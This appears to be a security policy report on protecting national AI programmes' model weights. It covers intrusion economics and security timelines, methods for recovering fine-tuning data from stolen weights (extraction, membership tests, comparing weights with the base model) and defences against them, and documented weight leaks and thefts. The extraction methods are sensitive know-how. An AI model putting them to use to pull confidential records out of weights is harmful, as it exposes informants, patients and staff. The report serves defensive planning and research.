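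Methods can stay useful for longer than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A thief without the chips or engineers to use a method could still sell it to someone who has them. This gives a programme that still trails the frontier a reason to protect the few ideas that other developers don't have.

An intruder who breaks into a poorly guarded laboratory in 2026 and stays hidden could still have access to its network when the laboratory trains something valuable. RAND points out that capable attackers regularly find software flaws years before anyone reports them, so fixing the known flaws may not shut such an intruder out. Knowing which staff administer the servers, are in debt or are unhappy can also be useful later.

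The worth of waiting inside a network can be put into a formula. Let *a* be the chance that the access survives each year, *t* the number of years until the model is ready, *p* the chance that the programme ever produces a model worth stealing, *V* what that model would be worth to the thief, and *K* the cost of getting in and staying hidden. Then

*value of early access = aᵗ × p × V − K*

As an invented example, suppose the access has a 50% chance of surviving each year of a two-year wait, the programme has a 10% chance of success, and the model would be worth $20 million. The first part is then 0.25 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $500,000. That would repay a professional hacker with a budget of $10,000, but not a crime syndicate that spends $1 million.

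The formula gives the true value of early access only if the laboratory's later defences would have kept the thief out. Otherwise it overstates that value, because the thief could wait and break in once the model exists. The teams in a national programme can also change. A spy who had infiltrated all five of South Korea's original teams would have seen two leave the contest within months, and could expect at least one more to leave by the end of 2026.

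By the same reasoning, a programme can help protect itself by moving to clean machines, replacing every password and key, and checking who still has access before it trains its first valuable model. These steps are cheap and don't require five years of construction, though they may miss an intruder who has recruited an employee.

### How long strong security takes

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) wrote that the measures needed to stop the most capable attackers might take significant time to develop and put in place. They gave five years, now the usual figure, as an example and didn't calculate it. They estimated about a year for the urgent basics, which include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and watching for insider threats.

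More recent plans are a little faster. Nevo's 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP) called for a national effort of two to three years to develop the tools for SL5. Nevo expected full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the leading laboratories, wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that this requires starting now. A developer can't add a shielded building, specially designed chips or properly vetted staff at short notice.

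RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could use proven technology to build strongly protected data centres for running finished models. Such a centre would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry, so it would suit a defence ministry better than researchers who change their code every day. It could be ready sooner than a secure centre for training new models, because training is still harder to secure.

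National programmes have an advantage in reaching SL5 because they have a government behind them by definition. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies can't reach SL5 alone, because it takes counterintelligence support and other powers that only governments have. But most of the countries in the CNAS index probably don't have a counterintelligence service that can hold off the most capable states. The American companies haven't reached SL5 either. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the task force's leader guessed that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3.

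The five-year figure also overstates what a programme that is still catching up would need. SL5 is meant to defend against the most capable states, which would target frontier models. A national model slightly ahead of the free ones is more likely to attract a crime syndicate or a routine operation by a state-backed group, which calls for SL3 or SL4. A well-run laboratory could put much of SL3 in place during the year or two it spent catching up. SL4 is harder because it includes physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

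The argument for starting security work early is therefore much stronger for buildings than for models. Most new national AI projects are infrastructure, and some of the data centres now being planned will still be running in the 2030s. An architect can include an isolated hall with its own power and a narrow data connection for very little money, but adding one to a finished building may be impractical. A government with no model worth stealing can sensibly plan for such a hall now and put off the expensive guards and vetting until it has a model worth protecting.

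### Programmes that publish anyway, or never arrive

A programme that does get close to the frontier may give its weights away. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 because it sells governments and companies the ability to run and control their own model, which they can't do without the weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the release on October 29, a little over three weeks after the preview began. Security capable of protecting Large 4 against the world's best spies would have taken years to build, and it would have kept the weights secret for only those three weeks.

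National programmes often have the same incentive to publish. Germany's project has "Open Source" in its name, and a ministry that wants local companies to use its model gains from every download. But publishing is easiest when a model isn't exceptional. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after reviewing what it could do in biology, chemistry and hacking. A government whose model reached that level would face the same choice, and its defence ministry would take part in the decision. A promise to publish, made years earlier when the model was weak, is not a safe basis for deciding how to build the data centre.

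Most programmes will never face the choice. The Stanford memo found that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise. South Korea has large electronics companies and a government willing to rent thousands of chips, but its models are still several months behind ones that anyone can download. It would be wasteful for dozens of countries to build highly secure facilities because two or three might one day need them.

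### Signs that a programme has crossed the line

A national model can become worth stealing once it passes the best freely downloadable model, which happens well before it reaches the frontier. The clearest sign is that it beats every downloadable model at a task a thief would want it for, such as finding software flaws. The scores should come from outside testers, on the same version of the same test, and preferably on questions that developers haven't seen. A lead of one or two points isn't enough, because the next downloadable release will probably erase it.

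A model's lead also has to last for the model to be worth stealing. If free models usually catch up in three months and the developer publishes after three weeks, a thief has little time to profit. If a programme stops publishing its best model, or postpones the release indefinitely, one of the main reasons for not guarding that model no longer applies.

Computing power gives earlier warning that a model may come close to the frontier. A government that orders tens of thousands of chips for one team, or whose supply of computing power grows about fivefold a year, is trying to keep pace with the frontier. It will usually announce the order long before the model exists, which leaves time for some of the slower security work.

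Other people's behaviour is also evidence of whether a model is worth stealing. If a programme finds thousands of fake accounts sending its model systematic questions, someone thinks the model's answers are worth copying and may think the same of its weights. Foreign governments that ask to test the model before its release have presumably reached a similar view.

No national programme is publicly known to have come close to the frontier by December 2026. Large 4 was the nearest, scoring one point above GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench, and its weights are free to download.

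## How much training data can be recovered from stolen weights

Whether a government fine-tune is itself a secret depends on how much of its training data a thief can recover from the weights. Researchers have recovered a great deal from some models and almost nothing from others. Much of the difference comes from how often a text appeared in training and whether the developer took precautions.

### Extraction, membership tests and subjects

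Suppose a foreign agency steals a model that a defence ministry has fine-tuned on 10,000 intelligence reports. The best result for the agency would be extraction, where it gets the model to reproduce passages from the reports. Failing that, it could run a membership test, which estimates whether a text the agency already has was in the training data. Or it might learn only what the reports were about, such as submarines.

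Extraction works only on text that the model has memorised, and a correct output doesn't prove memorisation. A model that adds two numbers correctly may have learned arithmetic without ever seeing that sum. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by measuring compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store the text with the model's help. So for any text

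*memorised bits = bits needed with a reference model − bits needed with the trained model*

where the reference model captures what is predictable about such texts in general. Whatever the trained model saves beyond that is information about this particular text.

### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorise by training small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As they added data, the memorised total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in four bytes instead of two raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

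Suppose the ministry's fine-tuning changes 200 million weights. At 3.6 bits each,

*200 million × 3.6 bits = 720 million bits = 90 megabytes*

If each of the 10,000 reports is 1,000 tokens long, the fine-tune has 72 bits of capacity for every token of training data. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes only 17 bits, so the fine-tune has room for every report several times over. The larger Apertus model, by contrast, was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, its 70 billion weights could hold about one-sixtieth of a bit per token, so it can't have memorised more than a small part of its pre-training data.

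The 90 megabytes is a rough estimate, since other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up earlier work as 2 to 4 bits per weight, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 in a different set-up. The closest match to a government fine-tune is an experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) on adapters, small sets of new weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen base model. Training an adapter is a cheap and common way to fine-tune.

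| Source | What the researchers trained | Bits per weight | Capacity of 200 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Small models from scratch | 3.6 | 90 MB |
| Tan and colleagues | All the weights of a small model | 3.95 | 99 MB |
| Tan and colleagues | Adapters on a small model | 2.0 to 3.4 | 50 to 85 MB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Small models on random data | 0.8 | 20 MB |

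None of these figures is a strict upper limit. In Tan's experiments, the amount stored was still rising slowly when training stopped, and the largest model had only 1.5 billion weights. The only strict limit is the size of the file, which is 400 megabytes for 200 million weights at two bytes each. The figures also measure information rather than the length of the text. Ordinary prose is so predictable that a good language model can compress it to roughly a tenth of its size, so 90 megabytes of information could encode several hundred megabytes of reports.

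In practice, models rarely use all this capacity. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions. By their measurements, it could hold several million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those sums, because the base model could already do most of them. A fine-tune's capacity shows that it could hold the ministry's archive, but someone has to test it to find out what it does hold.

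### Drawing out passages word for word

The most thorough test on real text used books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and did the same again, to the end of the book. That chance is the product of the chances of the individual tokens:

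*p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀*

Even if the model gave every correct token a 90 percent chance, *p* would be only about 0.5 percent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1 percent, or about one success in a thousand attempts. To check that passages weren't meeting this threshold by luck, they ran the same test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely passage had a *p* about ten trillion times smaller than the threshold.

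Most models had memorised very little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. But it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and the researchers got it to write out a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from the opening words. Passages with at least a 1 percent chance of extraction covered 91 percent of that book. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel, the figure was 0.38 percent. So even if the average is low, a thief may be able to recover a few of a ministry's documents almost in full.

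Tests for exact wording also miss some of what a thief could use. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86 percent chance of reproducing with at most five small changes. Such small errors would matter little to a spy. Chat training that makes a model less likely to recite text also offers little protection, since *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that it hides memorised text without removing it.

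### Why repeated and unusual texts are most at risk

Training rewards a model for predicting each token well. A model can predict most of an ordinary sentence from general knowledge of the language, so it has little to store. An account number or a code name can't be worked out from anything else, so the model can predict it only by storing it. Each repetition strengthens what is stored. For Harry Potter, the many copies and quotations online probably provided repetitions beyond the copy in the training set.

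Tan and colleagues measured this by planting invented secrets in a small model's training data. Each secret was an eight-digit identity number for a made-up user, and training made three passes through the data. The odds in the last column follow from their averages, assuming the thief knows the user's name and asks the same question as in training.

| Times the number appeared in the data | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Rough odds that one guess is right |
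|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

A number that appeared once in the training data left a barely useful trace in the weights. If a number appeared four times, a thief who made a few hundred attempts would probably see the right number among many wrong ones.

The number of times a secret must appear in the training data before a model reproduces it varies a good deal between models. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion weights on data containing email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between one and 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text that came just before an address or number. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B produced at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times. Gemma 3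 1B needed 50 appearances to reach half, and VaultGemma, which Google had pre-trained with privacy protection, produced less than half even at 50. The simulated attacker could only send text to the model. A thief with the weights can also see the exact probability of every token, so these results probably understate the risk from theft.

Experiments with real hospital records produce similar results to those with planted secrets, which are artificial. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose patients using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the legal term for names, dates and other details that can identify a patient. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 cases of other sensitive material, such as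 diagnoses and family relationships. These records are the nearest stand-in for a government archive in published research because they are confidential, written by professionals, and mention the same people and phrases repeatedly.

Later training doesn't reliably remove such material. In the same study, up to 87 percent of what models had memorised from medical texts remained after fine-tuning on another task. A ministry that takes a model trained on secret files and reuses it for some harmless purpose should assume that the model still contains parts of those files.

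### Testing whether a known document was used

A membership test can't reveal a new text, because the thief has to supply the text being tested. It can still help a spy agency that has, for example, passed a false report to a suspected double agent. The agency could test whether that report had reached the ministry's files.

Researchers score membership inference tests by the chance that a text from the training data ranks above one that wasn't in it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even strong tests do badly on pre-trained models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights, some with a given text and some without, to learn how the text's presence changes a model's predictions. The test never reached 0.7 under normal training conditions.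 Repetition makes training texts easier to detect, as it makes them easier to extract. For a model with 44 million weights, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers made two passes over half as much data.

Fine-tunes are much easier to test because fine-tuning uses far less data and often repeats it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights, on news articles and their summaries. Its test for whether a text was in the training data scored 0.895 after one pass through the data and 0.957 after three. After three passes, it identified 90 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others.

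The test would often be less useful in practice than that sounds. Suppose the agency has 10,000 documents that might be in the ministry's files, and 100 of them are. The test would flag 90 of those 100 but also 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its hits would be wrong. It works best for an agency that has a few documents and good reason to think each one is in the files.

A thief who can tell that a text was in a model's training data can't necessarily extract it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership test scores and extraction in their models, and in some cases Morris and colleagues couldn't extract anything even though a membership test scored 0.97. So if a ministry tries and fails to extract its reports from a model, a thief may still be able to tell that the model was trained on them.

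### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

It helps the thief if the base model is public. The fine-tune's weights are the base's weights plus a comparatively small change from the ministry's reports, so with both files the thief can subtract:

*change made by fine-tuning = weights of the fine-tune − weights of the base*

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels out everything they have in common. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) warned that an organisation that fine-tunes a public model on its own data exposes the data to anyone who has both versions. With an adapter, the thief doesn't have to subtract, because the developer has already stored the change as a separate file. The 200 million adapter weights in the example would take up 400 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for a model the size of Apertus 70B, so they would also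 be much easier to smuggle out.

The subject of the training is the easiest thing to recover this way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the activity inside 33 fine-tuned models with that inside their original models as they processed unrelated web text. The differences still pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent that saw these comparisons worked out the broad purpose of 91 percent of the fine-tunes, while the best agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 percent. Concealing which version of a model the fine-tuning started from may not help. In a smaller test, the agent did about as well with comparisons to an earlier base model, from before chat training.

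Comparing the two models can also recover details of the training data. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, compared the models' next-token predictions and amplified the differences. They used fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights, which other researchers had trained on AI-written documents about invented facts, such as a fictitious drug approval. In 16 of 20 cases, the method recovered at least two specific names, numbers or other details without any hint about the subject. It also repeatedly produced the name of Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert who wasn't part of the intended facts. The AI that wrote the documents had reused her so often that she appeared in 25 to 56 percent of the texts in four of the five document sets. With a model trained on a real archive, the same method might reveal the name of an officer who signs most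 of the reports.

These narrow fine-tunes were unusually easy targets because each was trained on many documents that repeated a few facts. Minder and colleagues found fainter traces in models tuned more broadly for a professional field, and almost none from general chat training. A model tuned on a ministry's archive would probably fall between the narrow fine-tunes and the chat models. If it were tuned only on reports about one country's navy, it would be closer to the narrow fine-tunes than if it were tuned on everything the ministry has written.

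Two other methods work on the same principle. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks the words that a fine-tuned model is more likely to produce than its base model is, and *WARP* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate the mix of subjects in its training data.

A thief who can't recover the training data might try to replace it. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searches public text for documents that would change the base model's weights in the same direction as the real fine-tuning did. One test targeted a model that sorts news stories into four categories. A new model trained on 1,000 of the selected documents got 80 percent right, compared with 66 percent for randomly chosen documents and 88 percent for the real data. The selected texts were barely more similar to the originals than random ones were. A thief could use this method to copy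 a skill onto a newer base model, but not to recover secrets, since every document it finds is already public.

### Defences and what they cost

Removing duplicates is the simplest defence. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on a large, carefully deduplicated set of texts, they could extract no more from those texts than from texts the model had never seen. The extractions that still succeeded were of text that any good model could predict. But deduplication doesn't remove facts that recur in different passages. If 40 different reports name the same informant, the name still appears 40 times after duplicates are removed.

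Differential privacy deals with individual records more directly. During training, the developer caps how much any one record can change the weights and then adds random noise. The result is a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about that record. For any two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record, and for any possible outcome,

*chance of the outcome with D ≤ e^ε × (chance with D′) + δ*

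A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives more privacy, and *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Noor and colleagues used an *ε* of 5 and a *δ* of one in 100,000, and couldn't extract any secrets from their four models, even those that appeared 50 times. With capping but no noise, secrets could still be extracted, but they had to appear more often. For Llama 3.2 1B, the number of appearances needed to extract half of them rose from ten to 50.

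The guarantee is weaker than that result suggests. With an *ε* of 5, the presence of one record can still make an outcome about 148 (*e*^5) times as likely. If a phone number appears in 50 records, the limit rises to *e*^250, which is too high to be meaningful. The researchers' failure to extract data that appeared 50 times therefore shows only that the attacks they tried didn't work. A ministry could get a real guarantee by treating all the records about one person as a single record, but that requires more noise, which makes a model less accurate. The loss of accuracy varied between models in Noor's experiments, so developers would have to measure it on their own.

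Apertus uses a less demanding method called Goldfish loss, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024). The developer leaves out a small share of tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training. These tokens remain in the model's input, but it never learns to produce them at that point in the text. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original. The method omits the same tokens each time a passage appears, so the model doesn't learn them through repetition.

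Goldfish training, in which a model does not learn from some of the tokens it reads, works well against long quotations. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models with 8 billion weights trained with and without it, scoring overlap with the original text from 0 to 1. After 128 exposures to a text, the ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most test passages, while the Goldfish model stayed below 0.4. Leaving out 2 percent of tokens did not measurably reduce performance on standard benchmarks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that both sizes of Apertus scored about 0.18, no more than for unrelated books, however often the text had appeared. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found a similar effect in models with 70 and 405 billion weights. Leaving out more tokens means more reading for the model. If one token in four is left out, it has to read a third more text to learn from the same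 number of tokens.

Goldfish loss is much less suited to protecting short secrets. If training skips 2 percent of tokens, a five-token phone number has a 90 percent chance (0.98⁵) of containing no gap. An informant's name that appears in 40 differently worded reports will almost certainly contain no gap in most of them. The method was designed to stop a model reproducing books, but a defence ministry has more to fear from leaked names and numbers. A fine-tune of Apertus also doesn't inherit the protection for new data, so Ticino's translation model would have it only if whoever tuned it used the same method again.

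The amount of training data that can be recovered also depends on the training method. Most fine-tuning is supervised, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones. Tan and colleagues found that supervised training stored most of the information in their planted secrets, while reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model rarely or never produced a secret and so was almost never rewarded for one. Reinforcement learning is therefore safer for a ministry that wants a model to write better summaries, but it doesn't help one that wants the model to learn what is in its files.

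A developer who mainly wants to hide the subject of the fine-tuning data can mix in unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues added as much general web text as fine-tuning data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, but some models also learned the intended material less well.

### What to expect from a defence fine-tune

If the ministry's developers used ordinary supervised training on top of a public base model, went through the 10,000 reports three times, and took no special precautions, a competent thief would almost certainly learn what the reports were about. The thief would probably also recover some of the names, code words and phone numbers that recur across dozens of reports, and could test with fair accuracy whether a particular document was among them. The thief could not recover most facts that appear in only one report without already knowing the words around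 them. Military reports often follow a fixed template, which might make those words easier to guess.

The thief would then have to decide which answers to believe. A model asked for the name of an informant will usually give one, whether or not it has stored any. Comparing its answer with the base model's helps, because a name that the base model would never suggest is more likely to come from the files. Even an accurate extraction shows only what was in the files, which may be false. Every claim that Brzozowski's method recovered from the invented documents was false, and a ministry could plant false reports in its own training data. Intelligence agencies are used to this problem and have other sources to check against. A criminal group looking for something to sell would find it much harder.

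Nobody has published a study of this kind on real classified data, so all of this is inferred from experiments on books, hospital records and planted secrets. The experiments could understate the danger, because the fine-tuned models in most of them were far smaller than A.X K1, and larger models generally memorise more. A state could also spend months on a single stolen file. But the experiments could overstate the danger too, because researchers usually give the model the exact words that come before the secret, or use training data that repeats a few facts far more than an archive would.

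A ministry can test for itself whether training data can be recovered from a model before deploying it. It can add invented informants and phone numbers to the training data, some once and some 50 times, and then have its own specialists try to recover them with full access to the weights and the base model. If they succeed, the weights need the same protection as the reports the model was trained on.

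## What thieves have taken so far

The arguments for guarding a trailing model depend on guesses about what thieves want, and the best check on those guesses is what thieves have taken. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no "confirmed, publicly documented" theft of model weights as of December 2025. Yet according to RAND, a leading model had permanently leaked at least once, and arguably twice, by 2024.

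These statements are compatible because RAND counted leaks. RAND cites news reports about Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model known as Miqu. In both cases, the developer had given the files to people outside the company, and someone then posted them online. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in.

The first statement is harder to reconcile with the case of NovelAI, a small American company. Hackers stole the weights of its image model and published them in October 2022. The finding of no thefts seems to hold for leading language models but not for AI models in general, and most national models have more in common with NovelAI's than with OpenAI's. There is also at least one serious claim for 2026, from an extortion group that says it took dozens of models from the drug company Novo Nordisk. The company hasn't confirmed it.

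### The theft of NovelAI's image models

NovelAI, which already sold a story-writing service, built an image generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, on a large collection of anime-style images. The image service opened on October 3, 2022. Three days later, hackers attacked the company's server and released the model and its training code for anyone to download. The stolen model was a fine-tune of a free model, which is also what most countries with a model project have built.

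The stolen model was much better at drawing anime than its base model, and NovelAI charged $10 to $25 a month for it. It had little value as a general image generator because it could draw only anime and the base model was already free. A thief stood to gain only the fine-tuning, but that was enough to make the files spread quickly.

Leaked models spread furthest where people had no good alternative. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, report that the leaked model and tutorials for it circulated on Chinese social media. China had no image generator of its own at the time, and policy, language and payment restrictions kept most people there from using foreign ones. The paper uses 197,068 orders from a leading Chinese platform where customers commission artists. It compares the market for anime character portraits, before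 and after the leak, with the market for wallpapers, which the model didn't affect.

They report that the average price of the portraits fell by 64 percent, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent. These figures are inconsistent as ordinary percentages, because such a large fall in price would have outweighed the extra orders and lowered revenue. They are consistent if they are changes in natural logarithms, which would mean that prices fell by about 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 percent. On either reading, the effect was large for a model that a small company had tuned from a free one. Artists who had joined the platform before the leak still won 97 percent of the orders, so newcomers with a free copy of the model didn't displace them.

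The Chinese users also show that the best downloadable substitute differs between users. A model that trails the frontier can still be the best one available to people cut off from foreign services. Free models are far better and easier to get now than in 2022, so a leak of this kind would probably matter less today, except in a niche they serve badly.

NovelAI couldn't get the files back. On November 12, more than five weeks after the theft, its owner Anlatan complained to Google about an online notebook that was distributing them, according to a copy of the complaint in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. The hackers' identity and motive remain unclear. They gave the model away, so they don't seem to have been trying to make money from it.

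### Two leaks by people with access

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers and government organisations. *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* (Computing) reports that a download link appeared on the forum 4chan on March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests. Vice, quoted in Fortune (2023), described the leak as the first time a big technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

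LLaMA was just behind the frontier. In Meta's own tests, the largest version, with 65 billion weights, performed about as well as the best models Google had described in papers. Less than two weeks after the leak, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly better. But no free language model came close to LLaMA, and within days of the leak hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

The leak did Meta little visible harm. The company said it would keep sharing its research, and in July 2023, less than five months after the leak, it published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so the leaked files were no longer worth having.

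The Miqu leak is the closest precedent for a national champion, since Mistral was already France's leading AI company. On about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users soon suspected that it came from Mistral. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed this a few days later and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. In the statement quoted by VentureBeat, he called it an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2 as soon as it could use its whole computing cluster. It finished four months before the leak, on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

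Miqu was an old, compressed copy, but The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most of the first tests by users. It beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as a service, in some tests and came second only to GPT-4 in one. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, and GPT-4 was already ten months old. Still, both Miqu and NovelAI's model started from free weights and became better than every free alternative at something. Further training can therefore improve a model enough to make it worth stealing, although Mistral's retraining was much more extensive than the fine-tuning most national programmes do.

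The visible users of Miqu were hobbyists. One converted the compressed files into a form that was easier to modify, and others merged copies of the model into larger ones. The download page for one of these larger models, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, includes a credit for the leak, a joke that nobody should use the model, and a pointer to Mistral's "newer, better, official models". Some hobbyists told others to use the model only personally because of the legal risk. A company that had built a product on Miqu would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

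Mistral didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Mensch left a comment there suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The company could joke about it because it had better models on the way, and Meta's Llama 3 replaced Miqu as the obvious free choice that April.

The leak should worry governments because it came from a customer's copy and could have happened even if Mistral's own servers were secure. Mistral had watermarked the file, which can help a developer trace a leak but can't undo it. A national model that hospitals, ministries and contractors run on their own machines can leak from any of them. If such a model is worth protecting, the developer has to protect it at the customers' sites too, or keep it on its own servers and let customers use it remotely.

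### What Novo Nordisk has confirmed

The Novo Nordisk case is the closest to a theft of private government models, because the models were specialised and, by the thieves' account, came with their training data. On June 11, 2026, Novo Nordisk (2026) disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its systems. Five days later an extortion group called FulcrumSec claimed responsibility. Insurance Journal's *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk and Attempted $25M Extortion* (2026) reports that the group had demanded $25 million without success and was considering selling parts of the data.

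The group's claims go well beyond what the company has acknowledged:

| Subject | FulcrumSec's claim | Novo Nordisk's position |
|---|---|---|
| Access | More than two months in its networks, including GitHub and Amazon cloud accounts | Unauthorised access to "a limited number of internal IT systems" |
| Personal data | Hundreds of thousands of records on employees, doctors and patients | Has warned people who may be affected to watch for phishing |
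| AI models | 33 trained models and 75 datasets | Neither confirmed nor denied |

The figures for the models come from Information Age, which reports that AI material made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes FulcrumSec said it had taken. The group later published a second batch of files. According to Paubox, the group said this batch held 30 models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of images from cell painting, a method of staining cells to see how a drug affects them. The numbers may be lower only because the group left some files out, or because it had miscounted or exaggerated before.

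Some evidence makes the claim worth taking seriously. Security Point Break (2026) quotes researcher Thomas Wilkan, who considers the group usually credible. The group also claims to have accessed the company's Hugging Face account, a plausible place to find private models. But an extortion group benefits from making stolen data sound valuable, and TechRepublic's *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Confirms Security Incident After $25M Hacker Demand* treats the scope and authenticity of the claims as unverified.

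Even if all the claims are true, these were not large models. Security Affairs' *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* mentions one checkpoint of 16.7 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, that is at most about 8 billion weights, and probably far fewer, because a checkpoint saved during training often contains other data. A free model of that size would easily beat it at general tasks. Its value would come from the company's experimental data, which no free model was trained on.

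The $25 million doesn't measure that value, because FulcrumSec demanded it for everything it stole, including patient records, and the company didn't pay. Security Affairs quotes an argument that a stolen checkpoint, unlike a customer database, doesn't lose value when it leaks. That may be true for a rival drug company that wants to use the checkpoint, but a thief who has published it can no longer sell it.

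It is also unclear whether FulcrumSec set out to steal models. A group that spends two months in a company's network can copy whatever it finds and decide later what to sell. Thieves looking for a ministry's personnel records could likewise take its fine-tuned model without having judged it worth stealing.

### Thieves who wanted something else

Several thieves with access to AI companies took other things. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to US prosecutors, Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, starting in May 2022. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding pasted material into a notes application and saved it as PDF files, which helped it get past Google's monitoring. Ding was also setting up an AI company in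 China at the time. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

Ding worked on computing infrastructure and took what that job gave him access to, so the theft doesn't show that he preferred designs to weights. But designs made sense for someone starting a company, because they would stay useful for longer than any weights from 2022. Few national programmes have comparable designs to steal, since most run on chips bought from Nvidia.

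Other intruders found a way to use a frontier model without copying its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had limited to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking skills. The access came through a contractor's systems, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026). TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group guessed the model's online address. The group had details of Anthropic's other models from a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data, and one member already had some access through contract work. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

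Stolen access is worse for a thief than stolen weights in some ways, because the owner can watch what the thief does and cut them off. But it is much easier to use. Running a model as large as Mythos takes a great deal of expensive hardware, and anyone who gets in through Anthropic's service uses the company's hardware.

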